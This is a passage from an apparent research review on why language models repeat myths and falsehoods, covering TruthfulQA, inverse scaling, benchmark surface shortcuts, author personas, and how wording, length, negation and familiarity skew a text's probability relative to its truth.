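In the 2023 setting, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the text can produce. Das and Srivastava point out that a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating only when it writes something absent from Wikipedia. Repeating an error in Wikipedia would not count. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from the training text as a further cause of false output, but do not model them. The bounds above therefore leave out every falsehood that a model learned from its training text.

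Suppose 80% of the passages that answer a question repeat a myth, and the other 20% give the true answer. The training loss is lowest when the model matches these proportions, so it learns to give the myth a probability of 0.8. More text from the same source would only make that estimate more precise.

Whether this model is calibrated depends on whether we compare its confidence with the text or with the facts. Its most likely answer has a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the passages agree with that answer, so the model is perfectly calibrated to the text. But the answer is false, so the model's confidence is 0.8 too high compared with the facts.

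An ordinary calibration test can hide this because it averages over many questions. Suppose that for each of 1,000 questions, 80% of the passages agree on an answer, and that this majority is right on 800 questions and repeats a myth on the other 200. The model is right on 80% of the questions with a confidence of 0.8, so it is also perfectly calibrated to the world. Yet it gets all 200 myths wrong, with the same confidence and semantic entropy (0.50) as on the other 800 questions. Its ECE is 0 on the full set but 0.8 on the myths alone.

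Good calibration on trivia therefore reflects the questions as well as the model. For those questions, the majority answer in the training text is right about as often as the size of the majority suggests.

A single figure of 0.8 applies only if the passages are otherwise alike. If encyclopedias mostly give the true answer and forum posts mostly repeat the myth, a model can learn the difference. A prompt that reads like an encyclopedia will then make the true answer more likely. This helps only where reliable sources read differently from unreliable ones.

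When nothing marks the false passages as unreliable, small models tend to assign higher probability to whichever version is more common in their training data. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million parameters on worked mathematical solutions, some of which followed a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models gave the false solution a higher per-token probability than the correct one in 72% of comparisons. When 80% followed it, that figure rose to 90%.

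### Errors that follow a rule

When the text is evenly split between true and false, the truth does not always have an advantage. As described earlier, Krestnikov found an advantage over random errors, with 59.0% of the probability on the correct solution at 86 million parameters, but none when the errors all followed one false rule, such as multiplying out a(b + c) as ab + c. In that case the correct share fell below 50%, partly because the false solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

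The usual test would have made the preference for the truth look much stronger, because it compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among ten wrong answers. The model is no more likely to give the correct answer than its training text is, but the correct answer beats each wrong one by 0.5 to 0.05, so it wins every comparison. In Krestnikov's data, the correct solution won 87.4% of such comparisons at 86 million parameters. It received 77.6% of the probability against only the wrong solution from the training text, and 59.0% against every wrong solution the error generator could produce.

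Krestnikov withdrew an earlier claim that training penalises errors that are harder to describe. The claim, made in an earlier version of the study, relied on the pairwise test. When the training text used two false rules instead of one, the correct solution's win rate rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%.

The distinction also matters when sampling answers from a model. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter models assigned the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. This may make the correct solution the most likely one, but a solution sampled from this set would still be wrong 64% of the time.

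Krestnikov then tested whether it matters that a model can predict the error. Each problem had a fixed list of possible wrong answers, 17.5 on average, and only the method of choosing among them for the training text changed. In one version the choice was random. In another, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of ten offsets was added to the true result. This is the learnable pattern described earlier, which lowered the correct answer's share from 55% to 43%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which the models learned less well, the share was about 49%. By contrast, making a false rule more complicated did not raise the correct answer's share. With a rule that stored 64 constants, the share was 51.3% at 86 million parameters, compared with 55.6% for a rule that stored one.

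So an error seems to survive training better if the model can predict it from the problem. But the models still favoured the correct answer, which held 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer used in the training text. Its overall share fell below 50% because the other wrong answers on the list also received some of the probability, and this may only mean that the models made less certain predictions in arithmetic after training. The two versions of the training text also contained different problems, so one set of models may have learned the arithmetic better.

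It is uncertain how far these results extend to the models people use. The largest model had 3.08 billion parameters and trained on less than half of its text. The network's design may matter too, since a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time against random errors. The method also needs a complete list of possible wrong answers, which is rarely available outside mathematics. For ordinary prose, Krestnikov could cleanly test only consistent falsehoods, made by swapping names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs (e.g. every "France" became "Japan"). The models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they showed no preference for the truth there either.

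Falsehoods in real text also appear alongside other text that may contradict them. For example, someone who multiplies out brackets wrongly will get a contradiction when they substitute numbers. When Krestnikov built checks of this kind into problems with a consistent false rule, the correct solution won 60.5% of comparisons at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4%. But this is again only the pairwise result, without the full share. It remains open whether a myth that contradicts much of the training text is easier to unlearn than one that contradicts very little.

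## Do models still repeat popular misconceptions?

Chatbots from 2025 reject most well-known myths when asked about them directly, whereas GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2021, repeated many of them. Much of the improvement seems to come from post-training, since base models from 2024 still repeated myths far more often than the chat models built on them. Even the chat models did worse in some languages than in English.

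*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that the training objective rewards because it is common in the model's training text. Models also give false answers because they have learned that text too poorly. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812 (the product is 152,643). A model that predicted its training text better would be less likely to make this mistake. But if the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis is common in the text, a model that predicts the text better will repeat it more often. Lin and colleagues therefore expected larger models, which predict text better, to produce more imitative falsehoods.

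### The TruthfulQA test

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and superstitions. The researchers began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without first testing them on the model.

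In the main version of the test, a model writes an answer and a person judges it. An answer is truthful if it contains no false claims, so "No comment" counts as truthful. A separate score records whether the answer is informative.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for one person who answered 250 of them with internet access. But only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. With an ordinary prompt, the same model was truthful on 20% of the questions and both truthful and informative on 18%, so the encouraging prompt mostly made it avoid answering.

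Larger models gave fewer true answers. With the ordinary prompt, 37% of answers were true for a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters, compared with 20% for the one with 175 billion. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model gave only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The second-largest model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

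As this example suggests, small models did well partly by giving uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly with model size, from 14% to 18%, but the share of false answers rose much more, from 63% to 80%.

Lin and colleagues also made a multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing. They computed the string probability of each reference answer separately, given the question, and scored the model by

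score = total probability of the true answers / total probability of all the answers

This test scores every model on the same reference answers, so small models cannot raise their scores by writing vague answers. Larger models still scored lower than smaller ones, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

### Was imitation the cause?

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions could have produced some of this pattern. They tested some questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept those it got wrong, so that model was bound to do badly on them. On the 380 untested questions, the average truth rating (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest. Over all the questions, it fell from 0.33 to 0.21, so the filtering exaggerated the decline but did not create it. GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used in the filtering, also became less truthful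 with size.

The larger models may also have done worse because the questions were oddly phrased. Lin and colleagues tested this with matched controls, changing one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense, as one might by replacing the mirror with a plate. If the phrasing were the cause, larger models should have done badly on many of the controls too. Instead, truthfulness on the controls improved with size in every model family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than smaller ones.

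These tests make it unlikely that the phrasing of the questions caused the false answers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not rule out weaknesses related to the questions' meaning. The tests are also indirect, because they do not count how often each myth appears in the training text. Imitation is still the most plausible explanation for most of the false answers.

### What happened to larger models

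In results that Lin and colleagues added later, the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI scored better on the multiple-choice version than medium-sized ones. But scores rose so slowly with size that a straight extrapolation gave one OpenAI series only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters. Anthropic's models improved with size only after extra training to behave as if they had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, they got worse with size, as GPT-3 had.

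Researchers use the term *inverse scaling* for cases where larger models do worse than smaller ones, and these cases are not limited to myths. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find more examples, described in *Inverse Scaling*, and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submitted tasks. They attributed the decline on one of these tasks to imitation of bad patterns in the training text. In that task, the model had to conclude from "if P then Q" and "not Q" that P is false, an inference that people often get wrong.

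In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. On the logic task, accuracy was 100% at 1 billion parameters, 0% at 8 billion, 58% at 62 billion and 76% at 540 billion. (Accuracy of exactly 100% or 0% suggests that the small models gave much the same reply every time.) Wei and colleagues also point to earlier results in which TruthfulQA scores followed the same U shape.

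They speculate that such tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. A small model can do neither task, a medium-sized one does the easier, wrong one well, and a large one can ignore the distraction. In the mirror example, a model would have to learn the superstition before it could repeat it, and would later learn that the question calls for a fact. Even with a U-shaped curve, the largest model may do no better than the smallest, as on the logic task. Asking PaLM to reason step by step, with one worked example, raised its accuracy on that task to over 99% at every size.

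More recent base models improve with size on TruthfulQA, though post-training makes a bigger difference. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) tested six open base models from 2024 and their instruction-tuned versions. On the English questions, the base models were truthful 46% of the time on average and the tuned ones 77%. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the Llama 3 base model's score by only one percentage point and the Llama 3.1 base model's by seven.

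Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, likewise report that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability. They also introduce a revised version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer per question. They estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tried, was close to human level on it, although they had no human score for this version. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so the test may no longer distinguish the leading ones.

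Some of the improvement may also come from memorisation. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

### Guessing the true answer from its wording

The revision was a response to criticism of the earlier multiple-choice format. Many researchers had begun to show models all the options at once, and several of the false options often paraphrased each other. Since only one option could be right, a model could rule out the paraphrases. Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. The original scoring avoided this problem by computing the probability of each answer separately.

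Evans and colleagues doubt that models used the trick much, because nearly all of them scored higher with two options than with the longer list. This is weak evidence, since random guessing gets 50% right with two options and at most 20% with five or six.

The revised version also has a shortcut. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each answer by six surface features: whether it opens with a negation, the number of negations, the amount of hedging, the number of words, the average token length, and how varied the vocabulary is. A simple statistical classifier given only these features, and not the question, distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its AUROC fell from 0.715 to 0.592 without the two negation features.

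Negation predicts truth in TruthfulQA because the questions are about myths. A myth usually claims that something happens or exists, for example that coughing can stop a heart attack. The true answer denies it, so "no" and "not" are more common in true answers. A model that tends to deny things could therefore beat guessing on the test without knowing any of the facts. Negation doesn't predict truth in general, because a true statement is as easy to deny as a false one. Namjoo and colleagues accept that a denial is often the right reply to a myth, but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, negation should not reveal so much about which answer is true.

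Namjoo and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters did better still, picking the true answer 83% of the time without being given the question. But a language model may already have learned that coughing does not stop heart attacks, so the 83% is weaker evidence of a flaw than the 68.9%.

To reduce the problem, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair of answers that most strengthened the surface pattern, then put back any pairs they could without exceeding a set limit. This left 476 of the original 790 pairs, on which the same kind of classifier was right only 52.2% of the time.

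Models don't necessarily use the shortcut. Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the cleaned set as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.915, compared with an average of about 0.96 for random subsets of the same size. So the shortcut probably explains little of the difference between those models, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

The shortcut matters more to people who use TruthfulQA to train truth detectors. Namjoo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the wording typical of a true one. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier chose the true answer 27% of the time after training on the full set and 45% after training on the cleaned set. Training on the cleaned set improved results for eight of the nine models, and the gain was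 statistically significant for five. It made no reliable difference on naturally worded pairs.

### Which misconceptions remain

In most studies that use other myths, recent chatbots reject them. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 popular claims about psychology were true, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In two sets of answers from an earlier study, people accepted 51% and 63%.

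This comparison has a similar weakness to TruthfulQA. The answer key marks all 50 claims as false, so a model that always replied "False" would get a perfect score. A few claims are also debatable, including the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people.

Myths about vaccines gave the clearest result. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on 11 myths from a list by Germany's public health institute. Each model received every myth twice, once as a question and once with the claim that experts agreed with it. Two medical experts judged that all 66 replies refuted the myth. The researchers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines, but the experts did not know which model had written which reply. The myths are also among the most widely debunked,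 and the models answered only one message each time.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports that language models made more errors about autism than people did, with an error rate of 44.8% compared with 36.2%. The study tested 178 people in Spain and versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini from May 2025 on 28 statements, of which 18 were myths and 10 were facts.

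However, their results for each statement do not fit the reported human error rate of 36.2%. On average, 22% of people agreed with a myth and 28% failed to agree with a fact, for an error rate of about 24%. The reported figure is much closer to the average rate of agreement with all the statements, true and false, which is about 37%. If the researchers counted agreement with facts as error, someone who accepted all 10 facts and rejected all 18 myths would have an error rate of 36%. They do not list the models' answers to each statement, so readers cannot use the paper to correct the comparison. It is poor evidence that models agree with more myths about autism than people do.

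There is better evidence that the language of the question matters. Calvo Figueras and colleagues had translators put TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The tuned models were truthful on 77% of the questions in English, 72% in Spanish and 55% in Basque, which has much less training text. Even the best one, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, fell from 84% in English to 73% in Basque.

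The base models seemed more truthful in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English, but mainly because they more often replied "I have no comment". One of the examples in the prompt gave this reply to a question about the square root of a banana. In Basque they rarely gave it and often repeated the myths. For example, when asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, they replied that you get two earthworms. These models are all from 2024, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

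The tuned models did better on questions about universal facts, such as why chameleons change colour, than on questions tied to a time or place, such as what US law forbids people to do to a flag. Some answered nearly 90% of the universal questions truthfully.

### Does a model infer what kind of author is writing?

Post-training could make models more truthful without teaching them new facts, if they had already learned both the myth and the correction. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model learns to recognise groups of similar authors, or *personas*. Reliable authors resemble each other, for example in their formality and in the facts they agree on, so a model that predicts text well can infer from the context whether a reliable author is writing and continue in the same way. Post-training would then only have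 to make the model write like a reliable author all the time.

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model settles on a kind of author before it answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on Alpaca, a tuned model from 2023. The probe predicted from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms) of about 0.65. This was better than chance but only weakly supports the theory. Like the P(IK) scores of Kadavath and colleagues, the prediction may partly reflect how hard the question is. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that the probe may detect false assumptions in the question.

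Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions made it more truthful on the rest, which concern unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 74% of its answers truthful, up from 39%, and people rated 58% truthful, up from 32%. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia did not help, so the gain did not come just from practice at answering questions.

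But the model may have learned to deny things rather than to write like a reliable author. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and later results from Namjoo and colleagues show how much negation reveals about which answer is right. On 83 questions from a different set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so the tendency to repeat myths carried over more clearly than the tendency to reject them. Repeating the fine-tuning with the 476 cleaned pairs would be a fairer test.

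Joshi and colleagues also trained tiny networks on equations attributed to invented authors, such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5", where A is the author and "op" is an invented operation with one true meaning and one false meaning. Some authors nearly always used the true meanings, and others nearly always used the false ones. If a new author had been truthful on the other operations, the network predicted a truthful answer on an operation it had never seen that author use. This pattern disappeared when the researchers instead made each of the original authors truthful on a different mix of operations.

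So a network can extend an author's reliability to a new subject if reliable authors form a recognisable group. This does not show that the network recognises truth, because the researchers chose at random which meaning of each operation to call true, and the network could learn the groups without knowing which one was right. It also received the author's name directly, whereas a real model has to work out the author from the text.

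Probes on these networks could recover both the true and the false answer before the network wrote either, which suggests that it computed both and then output the one that matched the author. Koopman and Zuccon found something similar in full-sized chatbots. They had a model write a passage for or against each psychological myth, then added the passage to the question. With passages against the myths, three of the four models accepted no myths, and GPT-4o accepted 8%. With passages in favour, Llama 3.3 accepted 65%, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%.

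## How far do wording, length and negation change a text's probability?

Wording, length and negation can each change a text's probability enough to rank a false statement above a true one. In one model, adding "not" to simple statements reversed the usual pattern, so that false statements tended to be more probable than true ones. Probabilities are most informative when the texts being compared are nearly identical, and they are a poor guide to which of two unrelated sentences is true.

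### The message and its wording

Hu and colleagues treat writing as two steps. A writer has a message to express, then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with a slip. The probability of a string s is a sum over every message m that could have led to it:

P(s) = Σ P(m) × [P(correct | m) × P(s | m, correct) + P(slip | m) × P(s | m, slip)]

They assume that slips are rare and that each message has exactly one correct wording. A grammatical sentence then has roughly the probability of its message, P(m). The same sentence with one mistake has a probability of about P(m) × ε × A, where ε is the chance of a slip and A is a factor, treated as constant, that depends on how many different slips are possible. Dividing the first by the second gives

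P(grammatical version) / P(ungrammatical version) ≈ 1 / (ε × A)

When two sentences have the same message and differ only in grammar, the message affects both probabilities equally, so comparing them shows the effect of grammar alone. A comparison between unrelated sentences also reflects how probable their messages are.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with "Cordelia went to the store herself", which is grammatical, and "He went to the store herself", which isn't. Suppose that people write about "he" going to the store 10,000 times as often as about Cordelia, and that the grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less likely. The ungrammatical sentence is then ten times as probable as the one about Cordelia. The fair comparison is with "He went to the store himself", which is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical sentence.

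Hu and colleagues found this pattern in real models. GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. In closely matched pairs, GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. When Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences from all the pairs, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones with an AUROC of at most 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

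Their theory and experiments concern grammar only. One can extend the argument to truth, but truth affects a different term in the formula, the probability of the message. A grammatical slip changes only the wording, whereas turning a true sentence into a false one changes the message. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have the same length and differ only in the city named, but the remaining difference in probability reflects how often people express each message. That depends partly on which one is true, and partly on how common the myth is and how often people mention each city. Comparing unmatched sentences is even less reliable, since "Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau" is true but probably less likely as text than the false claim about Sydney.

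In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ranked pooled true and false statements on six topics by perplexity. For the English statements, the AUROC was 0.72, which is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing but too low to sort individual claims reliably.

Answers to questions from a single benchmark fall between these extremes, because they resemble each other in form and subject. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports that, within one question set, a model's more probable answers were usually right more often than its less probable ones. The strength of the relation depended on the model and the question set. On IFEval, which tests whether replies obey formatting instructions, the more probable replies were right less often.

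### When correct wordings compete

A correct answer can also be less probable than a wrong one because its probability is split between several wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the options. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. "Whirlpool bath" can then be less probable than "puddle" simply because the phrase is rare. Similarly, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

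The answer probability would solve this, but computing it exactly requires every wording. Holtzman and colleagues instead divide by how probable the answer is without the question:

score = p(answer | question) / p(answer | a neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.001 and 0.00002. After the question, "puddle" is five times as probable as "whirlpool bath". But "whirlpool bath" is 200 times as probable after the question as after the neutral prompt, and "puddle" only 50 times, so the corrected score is higher for "whirlpool bath", the right answer.

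With the largest GPT-3, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61% to 67% on the common-sense questions that include the bath example. But accuracy fell from 74% to 63% on the easier of two sets of school science questions.

Competition between wordings may not be what the correction fixes, however. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition could matter at all. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Only 0.10 is left for every other string. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach 0.45 and still lose. In general, competition cannot change the model's choice if

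1 − total probability of the listed options < probability of the top option − probability of the second

Researchers can meet this condition by showing the model the options, along with a solved example or two. With two examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' choices. Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the listed options, as it should have if competition had been the main problem. It rose for some models but fell substantially for OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3, both base models. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that dividing by the prior generally lowered accuracy for the models that benefited from seeing the options.

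They point to a side effect that may contribute to such losses. An answer that is right for many questions has a high prior probability, so dividing by that probability penalises it. The correction removes the advantage that some answers have only because of their wording, along with the advantage that others have because they are often correct.

### Length and word frequency

No cut-off on string probability can separate all true sentences from false ones. Hu and colleagues make this argument about grammaticality, and it also applies to truth. Suppose a false sentence has a probability of one in a billion. The probabilities of all complete strings add up to at most 1, so at most a billion strings can be at least that probable. But true sentences can be any length, so there are infinitely many of them, and all but at most a billion are less probable than the false one.

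The usual way to correct for length is to average the log probability over the tokens. In the experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 58% to 77% at choosing how a passage continues, but lowered it from 74% to 67% on the easier school science questions. Averaging therefore introduces distortions of its own, and which score works better depends on the answer options.

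A further correction subtracts the log of each word's overall frequency:

score = (1/N) × Σ [log p(word | preceding words) − log p(word)]

A name like "Cordelia" might have a probability of 0.0001 in some context and an overall frequency of 0.000001, while "he" has a probability of 0.05 and a frequency of 0.005. The context makes "Cordelia" a hundred times as likely as usual and "he" only ten times, so a score that compares each word's probability with its overall frequency doesn't penalize the sentence for containing a rare name. This score and the plain average did best of the five that Hu and colleagues compared, though both stayed within the limit of 0.75. Neither can correct for how rarely people express a particular message.

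Length can also make a confidence score look better than it is. Scores based on string probability rate longer answers as less certain. Many automatic measures of whether a free-form answer is correct also depend on length, and ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, favours shorter answers. A confidence score can then seem to predict correctness partly because it and the correctness measure both favour short answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that merely counting tokens or characters competed well with real confidence measures under such grading, but came last when a language model graded the answers.

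A word's probability depends on how well it fits the topic as well as on its frequency, and a word that fits can get a higher probability even when it makes the sentence nonsensical. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, gave base models pairs of sentences that differed in one word. In one pair, either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. The explorer version is odd but possible, while the brake version is impossible but uses a word more closely related to cars. On pairs of this kind, every model tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The models did much better when the possible sentence was also typical.

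The models also did better when the word in the possible sentence was common, and worse when the word in the impossible sentence was common. None of the ten Pythia models tested, which ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, rose above chance on the hardest pairs at any stage of training. The sets are small, with 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, and cover only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living thing can. They also test possibility, which is weaker than truth, because an explorer who could write a parking ticket may not have written one.

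### Adding "not"

Negation shows most clearly that a probable statement need not be a true one. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote simple statements about which country a city is in and what a Spanish word means, and then negated each one. They measured how the log probability of a statement in LLaMA-2-70B correlated with whether it was true:

| Statements | Correlation between log probability and truth |
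|---|---|
| City is in country | 0.85 |
| City is not in country | −0.63 |
| Spanish word means English word | 0.95 |
| Spanish word does not mean English word | −0.89 |

After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was France. Paris and France belong together in the training text, and the "not" did too little to separate them. The plain statements can thus make probability look like an excellent measure of truth when it may only measure how closely two words are associated. (Marks and Tegmark used the negated statements to check that their probes were not simply detecting probable text.)

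The variety of true negations would weaken the correlation, but would not by itself make it negative. Paris is not in Japan, Brazil or nearly two hundred other countries, so each true statement can receive only a small share of the probability. But a model that spread its probability over those statements would still give "Paris is not in France" less than any of them.

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the studies of newer models instead measure whether "not" changes a model's answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave each model a prompt and its negation separately. When a model answered the original prompt correctly, it changed that answer under negation only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. When it did change the answer, it usually gave a suitable alternative. Models changed an answer less often when it had been more probable, so high confidence in a plain statement went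 with more errors on its negation.

A model can respond to "not" and still answer incorrectly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the probabilities of two answers, one that suits the plain prompt and one that suits the negated prompt. Accuracy on the negated prompts was poor, but adding "not" moved the ratio of the two probabilities in a consistent direction. For example, France might be 1,000 times as probable as Japan after "Paris is in" and 20 times as probable after "Paris is not in". Adding "not" would have reduced the ratio by a factor of 50, but the model would still give the wrong country. It is unknown whether the correlations in the table would also be negative for a 2026 model.

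How negation relates to truth also depends on which statements people chose to negate, since denials of myths, as in TruthfulQA, are usually true.

### Familiar and unfamiliar statements

A false statement about real places can be more probable than any statement about invented ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of statement in 21 open models: true ones (Surat is in India), false ones (Palembang is in the Dominican Republic), fictional ones from well-known stories (Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean), and ones with made-up names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

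When the statements were ranked by the average probability of their final term, such as the country, true statements came first on average, followed by false, fictional and then invented ones. Fictional statements that were correct within their story ranked higher than fictional statements as a whole, but still below false statements about the real world.

Some of this order is inevitable, because no model could predict a newly coined word like "Jamoates". But real names are also new at first. A model would give a true statement about a drug named last month about as low a probability as a statement with an invented name, so a filter that kept only probable statements would discard it while accepting some familiar falsehoods.

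Unfamiliar statements also changed the models' answers about other claims. Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements before a true one and asked whether the true one was correct. They measured how often models no longer accepted a true statement that they had accepted on its own. For cities, the median rate was 51% to 53% after invented statements and 17% to 27% after fictional ones. For word definitions, it was 49% to 67% after invented statements and 29% to 34% after fictional ones. Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, since a hundred claims about places that don't exist could also lead a model to treat the next question as make-believe.

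A cleaner test changes a claim's presentation but not its meaning. Srey and colleagues tested the same statements in eight languages. Perplexity separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.72 in English, but only 0.58 in Thai and 0.56 in Hindi. The models may encode fewer facts in Thai and Hindi, or they may encode the facts but reflect them less reliably in their outputs.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, also made smaller changes within English. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, or rearranged sentences to sound like the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then computed P(True), which was still sensitive to wording even though it concerns the claim itself rather than the probability of the string. On simple statements in their original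 form, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separated true from false almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but the AUROC fell as the changes raised the statements' average perplexity. Probes trained on the model's internal activations also got worse, though less steeply.

The decline remained when Haller and colleagues kept only benchmark questions that the model had answered correctly in their usual form, so a lack of knowledge does not explain it. Larger Llama models were no more robust. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, statements with low perplexity contained more phrases common in that text. This supports reading perplexity as a measure of familiarity. Some of the altered sentences may simply have been harder to understand, since heavy typing errors can hide a name and machine translation can change a sentence's meaning.

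Changes that wouldn't confuse a reader can also affect a model's verdict on a claim. *NumPert* (2025) tested how well models could classify numerical claims as true or false, and replaced exact figures in true claims with approximations or ranges that kept them true. Most models then classified more of the true claims as false, although the increase was modest.

### Tasks with one right answer

In the experiments described so far, an unfamiliar statement may also be one the model knows less about. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, avoided this problem by using tasks that need no knowledge of the world and have only one right answer, such as decoding a simple cipher. The decoding rule is the same whether the hidden message is a natural sentence or a jumble of words. If a model simply followed the rule, the probability of the answer as text would not affect its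 accuracy.

The probability of the correct output made a large difference to GPT-4's accuracy. It decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not. The probability of the input mattered less. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in the same cipher, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones.

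The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. A cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places appears over a hundred times as often on the internet as one that shifts by 12, though neither is harder to decode. McCoy and colleagues encoded the same sentence, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", in both. GPT-4 decoded the common version perfectly. It decoded the rare one as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is wrong but gives a reader who judges by how natural it sounds no reason to doubt it.

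Training a model to reason reduced these effects but did not remove them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens to reach improbable answers.

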